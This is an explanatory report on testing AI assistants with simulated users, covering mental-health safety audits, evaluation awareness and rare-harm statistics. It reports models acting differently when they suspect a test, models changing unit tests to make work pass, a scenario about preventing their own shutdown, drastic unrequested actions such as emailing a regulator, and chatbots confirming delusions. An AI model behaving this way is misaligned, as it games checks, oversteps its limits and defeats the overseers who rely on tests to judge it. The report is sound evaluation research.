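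In ImpactBench, the assistants avoided the harmful behaviours in 53.1% of the conversations that tested for them, ranging from 29.8% for DeepSeek V4 Flash to 68.4% for GPT-5.6 Terra. Such a large gap under similar conditions probably reflects a real difference between the assistants. The overall failure rate of 46.9% may not hold for real users, however, because the simulated users often pushed hard. Ten experts reviewed 86 of the conversations and judged that the simulated user put significant or extreme pressure on the assistant in 70.9% of them. In one conversation, Terra helped a user weigh up a job offer sensibly, but told them to turn it down after they got frustrated and demanded a definite answer. Real users certainly make such demands, but ImpactBench cannot measure how many do.

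### Checks on simulated users in distress

*A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* used Petri to run its 30 psychiatric profiles against nine chatbots. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played the users. Its instructions described the symptoms and beliefs of someone with, for example, psychosis or mania, and told it to steer the conversation towards a safety failure while staying in character. Each conversation ended after ten exchanges, or earlier if the auditor judged that the chatbot had failed.

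The chatbots behaved worst with simulated users who had psychosis or mania, and their replies became more concerning as conversations went on. They behaved this way much less with simulated users who had no psychiatric vulnerability, so the failures weren't just how the chatbots usually respond. The researchers also took the user's message just before the first seriously concerning reply in a conversation, rewrote it to be calmer, and had the chatbot answer again. The new reply was much less concerning, so a single message from the simulated user can determine whether a conversation counts as a failure.

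The study has the most thorough validation of any recent test of this kind. In 488 ratings, 27 clinicians gave the exchanges an average of 4.15 out of 5 for realism and called only 1% clearly artificial. They also rated how concerning the replies were, and these ratings had a correlation of 0.49 with the judge model's and 0.41 with one another's. The judge is therefore about as good as one clinician, although clinicians evidently don't agree much on what is concerning.

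These ratings show that a clinician finds the messages believable when judging one exchange at a time, but not that people with psychosis write such messages or that the 30 profiles include what they most often say. The researchers call their results a "clinically meaningful risk floor". That is fair if it means that a real user could encounter each failure they found. It can't mean a minimum failure rate, because a simulated user instructed to provoke failures may well get more of them than real patients do.

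A chatbot's safety score can depend on which models play the user and the judge. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the safest of the nine chatbots, scoring 1.02 on a scale where 1 means no concerning behaviour. In that test, the same model also played the user, and a Claude model was the judge. When GPT-5 took over both roles, the score rose to 1.9, which was still better than the next chatbot's 3.02.

Other tests have been validated less thoroughly or with less reassuring results. The *VERA-MH Concept Paper* (2025) describes an early check of VERA-MH, a suicide-risk test, in which clinicians generally considered the simulated users highly realistic. In the larger check in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, clinicians rated the users' way of communicating only "somewhat realistic". Their judgement of a user's suicide risk matched the level specified in the user's instructions in only 71.6%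 of 208 ratings. In nine out of ten of the other ratings, they judged the risk to be lower. Some of these lower ratings probably reflect accurate simulation, since several users were meant to conceal their risk. But if a simulated user fails to convey a danger described in its instructions, the test might penalise the assistant for missing something that clinicians would miss too.

For *SAFE-Teen*, four clinicians compared two candidate simulators on ten conversations that they knew were simulated. In *Assessing Risks of Large Language Models in Mental Health Support* (2026), reviewers rated simulated therapy patients above the midpoint for realism, but one said the dialogue sounded "like a dramatic Disney movie". Another complained that the two models got stuck in a loop arguing about a metaphor.

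*DischargeBench* (Jang, Jang and colleagues, 2026) tests assistants that explain to hospital patients what to do when they go home. A second model monitors the simulated patient and makes it rewrite any turn that seriously departs from its role. Two emergency physicians also talked to 48 of the simulated patients, which is a better check than reading transcripts because they could ask whatever they liked. After talking to the assistant, the simulated patient answers questions about its care. The researchers first remove the medical details from its instructions so that it can't repeat them. They can't remove the model's general medical knowledge, which was also a problem in the Oxford medical study. Jang and colleagues offer the benchmark as a screening step before tests with people, not as evidence that an assistant is ready for patients.

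### When the assistant notices the test

A language model can recognise a test, which is called evaluation awareness, and may then behave differently. Earlier research on spoken dialogue systems never had to deal with this, because the telephone systems of 2005 had no way to represent the possibility that their caller was a program. Nolan (2025), in *‘I think you’re testing me’*, reported an early and conspicuous example, in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 told safety researchers that it would prefer them to be honest about what was happening.

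Its effect on a test depends on two things. Suppose an assistant recognises the test in a share a of the conversations. Let h₁ be its harm rate when it does and h₀ its harm rate when it doesn't. The test then measures

a·h₁ + (1 − a)·h₀.

Suppose an assistant's harm rate is h₀ when it doesn't suspect a test and h₁ when it does, and that it suspects a test in a share a of test conversations. If it hardly ever suspects a test in real use, its real harm rate is close to h₀, and the test understates that rate by about a(h₀ − h₁). With h₀ at 4%, h₁ at 1% and a at 40%, the test gives 2.8%. If the assistant behaves the same either way, h₀ and h₁ are equal and awareness doesn't bias the result, however common it is. The test can also overstate the harm rate if an assistant that recognises the test complies with a harmful request because it thinks nobody can get hurt.

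The easiest way to check whether an assistant recognises a test is to count how often it mentions being tested in its replies or written reasoning. This count misses cases where the assistant recognises the test but doesn't say so. The study that used 30 psychiatric profiles found no case in which a chatbot recognised the audit. The conversations may have been convincing, but Claude Sonnet 4.5, the safest chatbot in the study, is known for noticing tests, so its not mentioning one is weak evidence that it noticed nothing.

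Researchers can also show a model a finished transcript and ask whether it came from a test. *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources* (Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger, 2026) found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes confidently labelled transcripts of real work with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, as tests.

They preferred a comparison. A judge model sees one test transcript and one real transcript, and has to say which is more likely to have come from a real user. The test transcript is then paired with others from a set of real ones. The realism win rate is the share of pairs in which the judge picks the test transcript as the real one:

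realism win rate = pairs in which the test transcript wins / all pairs.

If a judge mistakes a test transcript for the real one in 2 of 20 comparisons with real transcripts, the test transcript's win rate is 10%. At 50%, the judge can't tell tests from real use. The judge's task is easier than the assistant's, because the judge knows that one of the two transcripts is a test and can read both to the end. A low win rate therefore shows that the test differs noticeably from real use, but doesn't prove that the assistant noticed during the conversation.

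The result also depends on which real transcripts are compared. Kissane and colleagues had Sonnet 4.5 compare real transcripts with one another, and it tended to pick the ones with harmful requests as the tests. When they gave Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 the opening messages of real harmful conversations, the models' output mentioned a possible test about 1% of the time, so an assistant can also flag a real user as possibly simulated.

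### Attempts to make audits more realistic

*Petri 2.0* distinguishes two kinds of clue that can make an assistant suspect a test. Some come from the surroundings, such as a user who behaves implausibly or a tool whose outputs contradict each other, and testers can fix these. Others come from the task. For example, a test of whether an assistant will abuse its authority has to give it some authority, which is itself suspicious.

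Anthropic tried two ways to make the test surroundings more realistic. It added a classifier that checks each of the auditor's messages and sends back any that are too implausible to be rewritten. It also rewrote the seed instructions by hand, adding concrete background, varying the names and places, and moving the opportunity for bad behaviour later in the conversation. On Claude models, the classifier reduced stated awareness of being tested by a median of 37.2%, the new seeds by 21.7%, and the two together by 47.3%. These are relative reductions, so with both fixes, an assistant that had mentioned the test in 20% of conversations would do so in about 10.5%.

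Most assistants misbehaved about as often as before. Several took fewer drastic steps that nobody had asked for, but apparently because some never found the planted opportunities, which the testers had buried in mundane material, and not because they behaved better. Anthropic also developed the fixes by trying to make models mention being tested less often, and had no firm evidence of how much their unspoken awareness had fallen.

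In one experiment, researchers tried to make the simulated user write more like a person by giving Petri's auditor a separate model to write the user's messages. This was a base model, with no training as an assistant, and it worked from many examples of real messages. In audits for sycophancy, the realism win rate of the user's first message rose from 23% to 47%, making these messages close to indistinguishable from real ones, but the win rate of the whole transcripts didn't improve.

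The judge's written reasoning suggests why. It cited unrealistic user behaviour in 21% of transcripts before the change and 7% after, but it still cited the harmful subject and a tidy story line, in which the user's troubles build neatly from one turn to the next. When the judge mistook a real conversation for a test, it often cited the harmful subject too, but rarely a tidy story line. The tidy story line is therefore a fault of the simulation that testers could correct.

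Simulators such as UserLM imitate people's messages closely, but a simulated user can still follow a plot even when every message looks real. Kissane and colleagues had no more success when they gave the auditor real messages from vulnerable users as examples.

Their main experiment, on programming, went much better. Petri's auditor normally invents the code that the assistant works on. The researchers instead gave the auditor real codebases and the tool definitions and standing instructions of real products. In each of five scenarios, the user asked the assistant to make a program pass its tests without changing them, but one test was impossible to pass. An assistant that changes the test anyway is reward hacking, which means meeting the letter of a goal by cheating. Against real Claude Code transcripts, the average realism win rate rose from 4.6% to 32.8%. The judge called the material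 "too clean" far less often.

In a more dramatic scenario, where the assistant learns that a new version will replace it and has a chance to prevent its own shutdown, using real materials left the win rate against a mixed set of real conversations near zero. Rewriting the seed to be more detailed and plausible raised the rate to 15.0%, and adding the real materials to the rewritten seed brought it to 19.3%. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) attributes contrived scenarios to auditors having to build everything from scratch, and starts its audits from recorded coding sessions instead.

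### Two readings of unchanged misbehaviour

In the programming audits, Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed the tests about as often after the improvement in realism as before. One explanation is that the assistant cheats when a test is impossible to pass, whether or not the situation looks real, so even the crude audits measured its behaviour correctly. Another is that the audits are still too unrealistic for a difference to show. The judge still identified the audit two times out of three (a win rate of 32.8%), and Kissane and colleagues point out that a model might change its behaviour only when it is more than 99% confident about which situation it is in.

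The experiment can't show which of these readings is correct, and with 50 audits in each condition, it may also have been too small to detect a difference. If the true rate of cheating was between 10% and 50%, a difference smaller than about 12 to 20 percentage points would not have been statistically significant. With the older Claude Sonnet 3.7, cheating rose slightly as realism improved, but the error bars were wide.

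Total misbehaviour can also stay the same because two effects cancel out. A more realistic audit may make the assistant less suspicious, which could increase misbehaviour, but it may also make the opportunity to misbehave harder to notice, which reduces it. The missed opportunities in *Petri 2.0* are evidence of the second effect.

*Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, 2026) made the changes in behaviour easier to see. In its method, critique refinement, the auditor drafts its next action and a second copy of the assistant under test criticises the draft's realism. The auditor then revises the draft, and the copy picks the version that looks more like real use. In the main experiment, four drafts each went through two rounds of critique and revision before a knockout contest decided which one the auditor would use.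 The researchers ran 149 of Petri's seeds on each of four assistants.

| Assistant | Realism win rate, ordinary audit (%) | Realism win rate, refined audit (%) | Concerning behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 26 | rose |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2 | 7 | rose |
| GPT-5.5 | 1 | 6 | fell |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14 | 23 | rose |

Another copy of the assistant judged realism, and this was the same model that had given the feedback. This resembles testing a dialogue policy on the simulator it was trained on, so the gains may partly reflect what that one model rates as realistic. Even so, no assistant's win rate came near 50%.

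Ahlqvist and colleagues attribute the worse behaviour of three assistants in refined audits to changes in the audits, rather than to the assistants no longer recognising a test. Refinement made the audits longer, more gradual and less blunt for every assistant. In an ordinary audit, the user tends to announce the harmful purpose, and Sonnet 4.6 refuses. In a refined one, a plausible colleague presents the harmful request as part of routine work, and Sonnet 4.6 often goes along with it, sometimes after noting the problem in its reasoning.

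GPT-5.5's misbehaviour in ordinary audits was mostly drastic action, such as emailing a regulator, when it found documented wrongdoing, was bluntly ordered to stand down and had no human it could reach. The refined audits never produced that combination, so GPT-5.5 raised its concerns inside the company instead. It had also said very little about being tested in the ordinary audits. A change in the harm rate after a realism fix therefore doesn't measure the effect of evaluation awareness, because the fix changes the test as well as the assistant's view of it.

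Refined audits also departed from their seed instructions, most of all when GPT-5.5 wrote the criticisms. GPT-5.5 considered the audit's purpose in about 9% of its criticisms, compared with 49% for Opus 4.8. A model that judges only realism will steer an auditor away from harmful situations, since most real conversations don't contain any.

When the researchers instead used a similar amount of extra computing to let the ordinary auditor continue for 235 turns over many branches, the worst branch showed more concerning behaviour than the refined audits did, but was much less realistic. Longer audits are currently the better use of computing for a tester who wants to find failures. Realism matters more when an audit finds nothing, because the tester then has to rule out that the assistant behaved well only because it recognised the test.

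### What the newest system cards report

The direct way to test whether awareness of being tested matters is to change only what the assistant believes. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, November 2026) tried this in a programming environment that tempts models to cheat, by adding a line at the start of the instructions saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. Claude Fable 5.1 cheated 57% of the time without the line and 53% with it. For Claude Fable 5.2, the line cut cheating from 34% to 7%.

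In the earlier equation, h₀ and h₁ are almost equal for Fable 5.1, which fits the reading that realism doesn't matter, but they are far apart for Fable 5.2. The true gap for Fable 5.2 could be larger, since it may have recognised the test in some runs without the line. But being told about a benchmark differs from working it out, and a model might take the line as a hint to behave. The experiment used one environment and took a couple of days, and its author calls the results very tentative.

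Developers have published more about how often their models recognise tests than about how this affects the models' behaviour. The system card for Claude Sonnet 5, from June 2026, reports that the model mentions being tested significantly more than earlier models did, and that its internal activity largely distinguishes tests from real use. Anthropic found only modest effects on behaviour at that point. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), revised in September, cautions that the absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability and should be considered alongside the findings on evaluation awareness.

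When Anthropic audited Claude Mythos 5.2, which is the same underlying model as Fable 5.2, it examined the model's internals instead of relying on what the model said. A judge scored each transcript on whether the model had internally treated the situation as a test and let that shape a real choice. The system card reports clear signs of this in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. But cheema (2026) points out in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the card gives little or no indication of whether those choices made the model look safer or less safe, or by how much. The card gives an estimate of a, the share of conversations affected, but not the difference between h₀ and h₁, which a reader would also need to correct the audit's scores. Readers can't use an estimate of that difference from an older model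 either, if one new version can change it as much as Fable 5.2 appears to have done.

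## Why the gap matters more, or differently, for rare harm

Even if an assistant never recognised a test, testing it with simulated users could still give the wrong harm rate, because their mix of conversations differs from that of real users. The same mismatch can leave a success rate almost unchanged and make a harm rate wrong by a factor of ten or more.

### The same mismatch in a common rate and a rare one

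Sort conversations into types, such as a user asking for a refund or a user hinting at suicide. Let P(x) be the share of real conversations that are of type x, Q(x) the share of simulated ones, and h(x) the chance that the assistant does harm in a conversation of that type. The real harm rate p and the simulated harm rate q are

p = Σ P(x) h(x) and q = Σ Q(x) h(x),

and the difference between them is

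p − q = Σ [P(x) − Q(x)] h(x).

The total variation distance, TV = ½ Σ |P(x) − Q(x)|, is the share of simulated conversations that would have to change type for the two mixes to match. Changing the type of one conversation can alter its chance of harm by no more than the gap between the highest and lowest values of h. Therefore

|p − q| ≤ TV × (max h − min h).

The same limit applies to success rates if h(x) is the chance of success.

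Suppose TV is 1%. If an assistant succeeds with 60% of real users, its success rate with simulated users must be between 59% and 61%, which is close enough for almost any purpose. If it harms 1 real user in 10,000 in some way, then by the same formula its rate of that harm with simulated users could be anywhere from zero to about 1%, which is a hundred times the true rate.

Current simulators are much further from real users than that. Mehri and colleagues reported a Jensen-Shannon divergence of 0.246 for their best simulator of coding users. The total variation distance is always at least as large as this divergence, so at least about a quarter of the simulator's conversations would have to change type to match those of real users. At that distance, the formula allows large errors even in success rates. Actual errors are smaller because success rates rarely differ between types of user by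 as much as 0% and 100%.

In an invented example, 1% of an assistant's real users belong to a vulnerable group, but only 0.1% of its simulated users do. The chance of harm is 2% in a conversation with someone from the group and 0.001% in any other. The assistant completes 60% of the group's tasks and 80% of everyone else's. The harm rate among real users is 0.01 × 0.02 + 0.99 × 0.00001, or about 0.00021.

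| | Real users | Simulated users | Simulated users, none from the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share in the vulnerable group | 1% | 0.1% | 0% |
| Task success | 79.8% | 79.98% | 80% |
| Harm rate | 0.00021 | 0.00003 | 0.00001 |
| Harmful conversations per million | 210 | 30 | 10 |

A developer who compared success rates would find that this simulator matches real users almost perfectly. But about 95% of the real harm happens to the 1% of users whom the simulator mostly leaves out, so it makes the assistant look seven times safer than it is. If the simulator left these users out entirely, the assistant would look 21 times safer than it is. Good results in the customer-service and tutoring comparisons are therefore weak evidence that a simulator will measure rare harm correctly.

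Comparing the two mixes type by type gives a more useful limit. If no type of conversation is more than k times as common among real users as among simulated ones, then the real rate p is at most k times the simulated rate q. In the example, k is 10 and the real rate is seven times the simulated one. If real users produce a type that the simulator never does, k is infinite, and the simulated rate puts no limit on the real one. Covering all the types therefore matters more than getting their frequencies roughly right. The simulators of 2005 already had weak coverage, since they produced too few unusual callers.

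Studies of realism are too small to establish k for rare types. Mehri and colleagues used 5,000 real conversations for each task. A type that makes up 1 in 10,000 conversations would be missing from about 60% of samples that size. They also added a small amount to every count, which keeps the divergence finite even when a simulator never produces a type.

### When a test finds no harm

Many safety tests find no cases of the worst behaviour they are designed to detect. If harm occurs in a share q of simulated conversations, the probability that n independent conversations contain none is (1 − q)ⁿ. This probability drops below 5% once q exceeds about 3/n. A tester who sees no harm in n conversations can therefore be 95% confident that q is below about 3/n, a result known as the rule of three. After 10,000 conversations without harm, this upper limit on q is about 0.03%.

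The limit applies to q, not to p. Suppose the tester in the invented example uses the simulator that never produces users from the vulnerable group. There is a 37% chance that 100,000 conversations will contain no harm, in which case the tester will conclude that the rate is below 0.003%, when the real rate is seven times that. With ten million conversations, the tester would find about 100 harmful ones and estimate the rate more precisely, at 0.001% give or take a fifth, but the real rate would still be 21 times as high.

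A tester who knew k could multiply the limit by it. If k were 10, 100,000 simulated conversations without harm would show that the real rate was below 0.03%.

Most tests set only loose limits even on q. For *Petri 2.0*, Anthropic ran 362 audits on each assistant. If a given harm appeared in none of them, the rule of three would only put its rate in such audits below 0.8%.

Detecting a kind of harm that nobody has defined yet takes more than one case. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues searched about 700,000 real ChatGPT conversations for new kinds of misbehaviour. They assumed that their automated search would reliably notice a new kind only if it appeared at least ten times, and they allowed for as many as ten new kinds. On those assumptions, they could rule out new kinds with a rate above about 0.003%, whereas the rule of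 three alone would give a limit of 0.0004%.

### Weighting simulated conversations

If a tester knows how common each type of conversation is among real users, a standard correction is to give each simulated conversation of type x the weight P(x)/Q(x). The weighted harm rate is

Σ Q(x) × [P(x)/Q(x)] × h(x) = Σ P(x) h(x) = p.

Statisticians call this importance weighting. In the invented example, conversations with the vulnerable group get a weight of 0.01/0.001, or 10, and the others get a weight just under 1. The group's contribution to the simulated rate rises from 0.00002 to 0.0002, and the total becomes 0.00021, the correct rate. If the simulator never produces users from this group, Q(x) is zero for that type, and weighting can't recover the group's contribution because there are no conversations to weight.

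The correction works on average, but a single test can still produce an estimate that is far too low. Among 10,000 simulated users, only about ten would belong to the group, and there is an 82% chance that the assistant would harm none of them. A better test simulates many more vulnerable users than a realistic mix would contain. If half of the 10,000 belong to the group, the tester will see about 100 harmful conversations with them, and can give each a weight of 0.01/0.5, or 0.02. So a safety test that consists mostly of simulated people in crisis can still be used to estimate the real rate of harm, if the tester knows what share of real users those people represent.

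Companies that run assistants can estimate such shares. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that about 0.15% of weekly users have conversations that explicitly indicate possible suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania. A realistic mix of 10,000 simulated users would therefore include about 15 people from the first group and seven from the second. OpenAI warns that small differences in how it measures such rare conversations can change the numbers considerably. Doubling a group's share in the simulation would roughly double the estimated harm rate for that kind of harm. The 0.15% also leaves out people who only hint at suicide, and an assistant may fail them most often.

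Researchers have used the same method on the assistant's side of the conversation. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often a model would give a harmful answer if asked the same question thousands of times. The researchers altered the model's internal activations to make harmful answers more likely and sampled from this unsafe version. They then weighted each harmful answer by the ratio of its probability under the original model to its probability under the unsafe version. This method needs coverage too, since the unsafe version must be able to write anything the original could. With 500 to 1,000 samples, its estimates generally matched those from 10,000 ordinary samples.

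The work also shows that testing one answer per request can miss most of the requests that a model will sometimes answer harmfully. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when it answered each once, with its most likely answer. With 10,000 randomly sampled answers per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them.

For conversations with several turns, Angell and colleagues propose generating the user's messages with a simulator. But their formula weights only the assistant's turns, so it would give an efficient estimate of q, the harm rate with simulated users, but would not reduce the simulator gap.

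### Errors that weighting leaves in place

Weighting by type assumes that a simulated user and a real user of the same type face the same chance of harm. The simplest of several reasons to doubt this is that the chance can depend heavily on how a request is worded. Angell and colleagues had another model rewrite each harmful request in 25 ways without trying to trick the assistant. Llama-3.1-8B had about a 1 in 8 million chance of answering "What is the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes?" harmfully, but a 28% chance when the question was reworded as "What is the leading method to encourage xenophobic stances?"

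That is the most harmful of the 25 rewrites, so a typical change in wording matters less. The models were also small, and each request was a single, openly harmful message, so the results don't establish that choosing a different verb would expose someone in distress to a million times more risk. But a simulated user who is politer and more explicit than real users differs from them in many words at once, so a tester can't assume that the chance of harm stays the same.

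The assistant may also behave differently because it recognises the test. Let h_S(x) be the chance of harm with simulated users of type x. Then

p − q = Σ [P(x) − Q(x)] h(x) + Σ Q(x) [h(x) − h_S(x)].

The left-hand sum is the error from the wrong mix of users, and the right-hand sum is the error from the assistant treating simulated users differently. In the invented example, suppose the assistant recognises half of its simulated conversations with the vulnerable group as tests and does no harm in those. The simulated harm rate falls to 0.00002, about ten times too low instead of seven. Weighting the group correctly now gives 0.00011, only about half the real rate. Recognition is common enough for this to matter. When asked, GPT-5.2 classified at least 98.9% of the transcripts in each kind of conventional test as tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations.

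Harm often happens after the conversation and depends on what the person does. h(x) can be written as r(x) × a(x), where r(x) is the chance of a harmful reply and a(x) is the chance that the person then comes to harm because of it. A simulated user can't come to harm, so a test with one can measure r(x), but a(x) has to be guessed.

Suppose the assistant gives harmful replies to 2% of the vulnerable group and 0.5% of everyone else. Of those who receive such a reply, one in ten people in the group act on it, compared with one in a thousand of the others. The group then gets only 4% of the harmful replies but suffers 80% of the harm. Tests with a simulator that leaves out the group would put the rate of harmful replies at 0.5%, close to the true 0.515%, but an estimate of actual harm based on those tests would be about a fifth of the true figure.

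There is some evidence that the users who get the worst replies are also the most likely to act on them. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, from one week in December 2025. Language models rated whether each conversation could distort the user's beliefs, values or actions, and whether there were signs that it had. The potential for distortion was more common with users who were vulnerable, emotionally attached to Claude or inclined to treat it as an authority. Among conversations with at least moderate potential, signs of actual distortion were also more common with those users. The study is observational, so these traits may not be the cause.

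### Measured rates in deployed assistants

Several recent studies have counted rare harms in real conversations, which shows what size of rate a simulated test would have to detect.

| Assistant | What the researchers counted | Rate per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude, December 2025 | Severe potential to distort beliefs, such as confirming a delusion | 76 conversations |
| Claude, December 2025 | Signs that the user had adopted a distorted belief | 48 conversations |
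| Claude, December 2025 | Signs that the user had acted against their own values | 18 conversations |
| ChatGPT with GPT-5.4, March 2026 | Encouraging harmful emotional reliance | 32.1 replies |
| ChatGPT with GPT-5.4, March 2026 | Reinforcing delusional, manic or paranoid beliefs | 5.2 replies |
| ChatGPT with GPT-5.4, March 2026 | Unsafe help with self-harm or suicide | 3.7 replies |

The figures for Claude come from Sharma and colleagues, and those for ChatGPT come from Williams and colleagues. The two sets of figures don't show which assistant is safer, because the definitions differ and a conversation usually contains several replies. Williams and colleagues also left out some traffic, including business accounts, temporary chats and conversations with attached files.

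When unsafe help with self-harm occurs in 3.7 of every 100,000 replies, a test with a perfectly realistic mix of users would need about 81,000 replies to have a 95% chance of catching one case. Low rates still involve many people. Sharma and colleagues calculate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 conversations a day with severe potential to distort someone's beliefs.

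The counts could be too high or too low. A language model did the grading, and if it wrongly flagged 1 harmless reply in 10,000, it would add 10 false cases per 100,000, more than the measured rate for self-harm. But a person who acts on bad advice may never come back to mention it, so Sharma and colleagues think their figures for actual distortion are probably underestimates.

In their results, the risk also varied widely by topic. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for some kind of distortion, compared with under 1% of those about software development, which made up around 40% of use.

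### Forecasting from small tests

After testing perhaps a thousand conversations, a developer would like to know before release what will go wrong in a billion. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) showed that this kind of extrapolation is sometimes possible. They measured each query's elicitation probability, the chance that the model's answer to that query shows the unwanted behaviour. Even when no answer in the test shows it, some queries have higher elicitation probabilities than others, and the pattern among the highest indicates what a larger set of queries would contain.

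Jones and colleagues found that the highest probabilities tend to follow a power law. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the riskiest 1 in 100 queries have an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁸, and the riskiest 1 in 1,000 at least 10⁻⁶. The size of the exponent has shrunk from 8 to 6, or by a factor of 0.75. If it shrinks by the same factor with each further tenfold increase in rarity, the riskiest 1 in 10,000 queries will reach 10⁻⁴·⁵, or about 1 in 32,000, and the riskiest 1 in 100,000 will reach about 1 in 2,400. In practice, they fitted a line to the ten highest scores in the test, where a query's score is −log(−log p_e) and p_e is its elicitation probability.

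The method was tested on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemicals and biological substances, using 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast how risky the worst query would be among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time, but some misses were very large, and the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or roughly a factor of 50. The method underestimated the actual value in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

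Jones and colleagues state that their method depends on the test queries and the later ones coming from the same source. In their misuse experiments, Claude wrote all 100,000 queries for each substance from a short instruction. The results therefore show that a small sample of Claude's queries (Q in the notation above) can predict a larger one. If real users ask in ways that Claude doesn't, a forecast that is accurate for Claude's queries may not hold for theirs. Jones and colleagues suggest taking queries from past use or a small public trial, and leave the effect of a changed source to later work.

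Later methods reach lower probabilities but don't remove this assumption. *Estimating Tail Risks* gives better estimates of elicitation probabilities, which Jones and colleagues mostly approximated by the chance of one specific harmful sentence or keyword. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) aims to estimate probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion by breaking a rare event into a chain of more common steps. If each of six steps has a one-in-ten chance of happening once the previous one has happened, the whole chain has a one-in-a-million chance, but each step can be measured with a modest number of samples. So far the target event is a single token (a word or part of a word), which is much simpler than a harmful conversation.

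Williams and colleagues based their forecasts on real conversations instead of simulated users. They took conversations with an earlier ChatGPT model, cut each one off after one of the user's messages, and had the new model write the next reply. For GPT-5.4, this method predicted 5.5 unsafe replies about self-harm per 100,000 (the actual rate was 3.7), 3.1 that reinforced delusions or similar beliefs (actual 5.2), and 10.6 that encouraged emotional reliance (actual 32.1). Across all 20 kinds of misbehaviour, assuming that the previous model's rates would continue was about as accurate, but the method was usually more accurate where a rate had changed by a factor of 1.5 or more.

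Its worst forecast, which was 21 times too low, was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a web browser as a calculator but acts as if it had searched for something. Most of that error came from differences between the test software and the real product. The largest error from using conversations with the older model, measured separately, was about 2.5-fold, so real people's conversations with one model were a fairly good substitute for their conversations with the next.

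In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) repeated the procedure with much older conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. The forecasts were also surprisingly accurate, off by a factor of about three on average, but errors were much larger for misbehaviour connected with tools and long tasks, which are rare in WildChat.

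Both studies generated only one new reply per conversation. Williams and colleagues found no meaningful improvement in early experiments with several turns, but one new reply can't show how a person would react to a model that slowly encouraged a delusion. The studies would also probably miss very rare failures, because a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of a million.

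### Where the mismatch matters less

This arithmetic doesn't apply to discovery, which needs only one plausible conversation. Axios' *Study* (2026) describes a test of this sort, in which the non-profit Transluce simulated more than 50,000 conversations between dozens of models and users with suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania. Most models were too willing to help with tasks such as writing a farewell note, even when the user's distress should have been apparent. A developer can act on that finding without knowing how many people ask for farewell notes.

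Finding failures and estimating how often they occur call for different ways of allocating the same number of test conversations. For estimation, a tester distributes the conversations to make the estimate of the overall rate as accurate as possible. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) instead ranks prompts that have produced no failure so far by how promising they look and tries those again, without first estimating a failure rate for each. Jones and colleagues point out that this kind of search can find behaviour too rare ever to come up in practice and miss behaviour it wasn't set up to find.

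Tests can also exaggerate harm. Anthropic advises people who write seed instructions for Petri to try drafts on older models that misbehave readily, and to drop those unlikely to reveal anything. This helps find failures, but it fills the test with situations in which assistants fail. OpenAI has a set of difficult prompts taken from real conversations in which models had misbehaved. GPT-5.4 gave unsafe replies to 1.3% of the self-harm prompts in that set, about 350 times its rate in real use. Difficult tests can underestimate harm too. The same set produced no unsafe replies about non-violent crime, although these occurred 11.4 times per 100,000 in real use.

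*Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) argues more broadly that tests overstate harm. The study examined Ash, an assistant built for mental-health support. On one published test, Ash answered suicide-related questions directly 11.27% of the time, which the study counts as failure. Clinicians also reviewed flagged cases from 20,000 real conversations. They found three mentions of self-injury that went without crisis resources, a rate of 0.015%, and no cases of suicide risk that did.

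The contrast is less dramatic than it looks. Most real conversations didn't involve suicide or self-injury, and among those flagged for either, the miss rate was 0.38%. The test also included harmless questions, and Ash almost never answered the most dangerous ones directly. Stamatis and colleagues ran the test without the separate safety system that protects Ash's users, and four of the six authors work for the company that makes it. The study supports the claim that a failure rate on selected questions is a bad estimate of how often an assistant fails in real use, but not the claim that Ash's real users are thirty or several hundred times safer than the test suggests.

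The mix of users hardly matters if the chance of harm is nearly the same for every type of user. When h(x) is exactly the same for every type, p equals q whatever P and Q are. An assistant that invents a legal citation in 1 answer out of 10,000, regardless of who is asking, would do so just as often with simulated users. Some failures in programming tasks may depend almost as little on the user, since the user often gives one instruction and the assistant then works alone. Harm to people in distress almost certainly depends on the user much more, because how they express themselves is a large part of what the assistant has to interpret.

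A test with a badly wrong mix of users can also rank two assistants correctly, provided that the same assistant is worse with every type of user. OpenAI's figures on an update to GPT-5 are consistent with this. In difficult test conversations about suicide and self-harm, the share of replies that met OpenAI's standards rose from 77% to 91%, so failures fell by 61%. OpenAI estimated a 65% fall in real use, though this included the effect of other new safeguards. For psychosis and mania, failures fell by 89% in the test and an estimated 65% in real use. For emotional reliance, they fell by 94% in the test and an estimated 80% in real use. All three improvements in the tests also appeared in the estimates for real use, but the tests overstated two of them.

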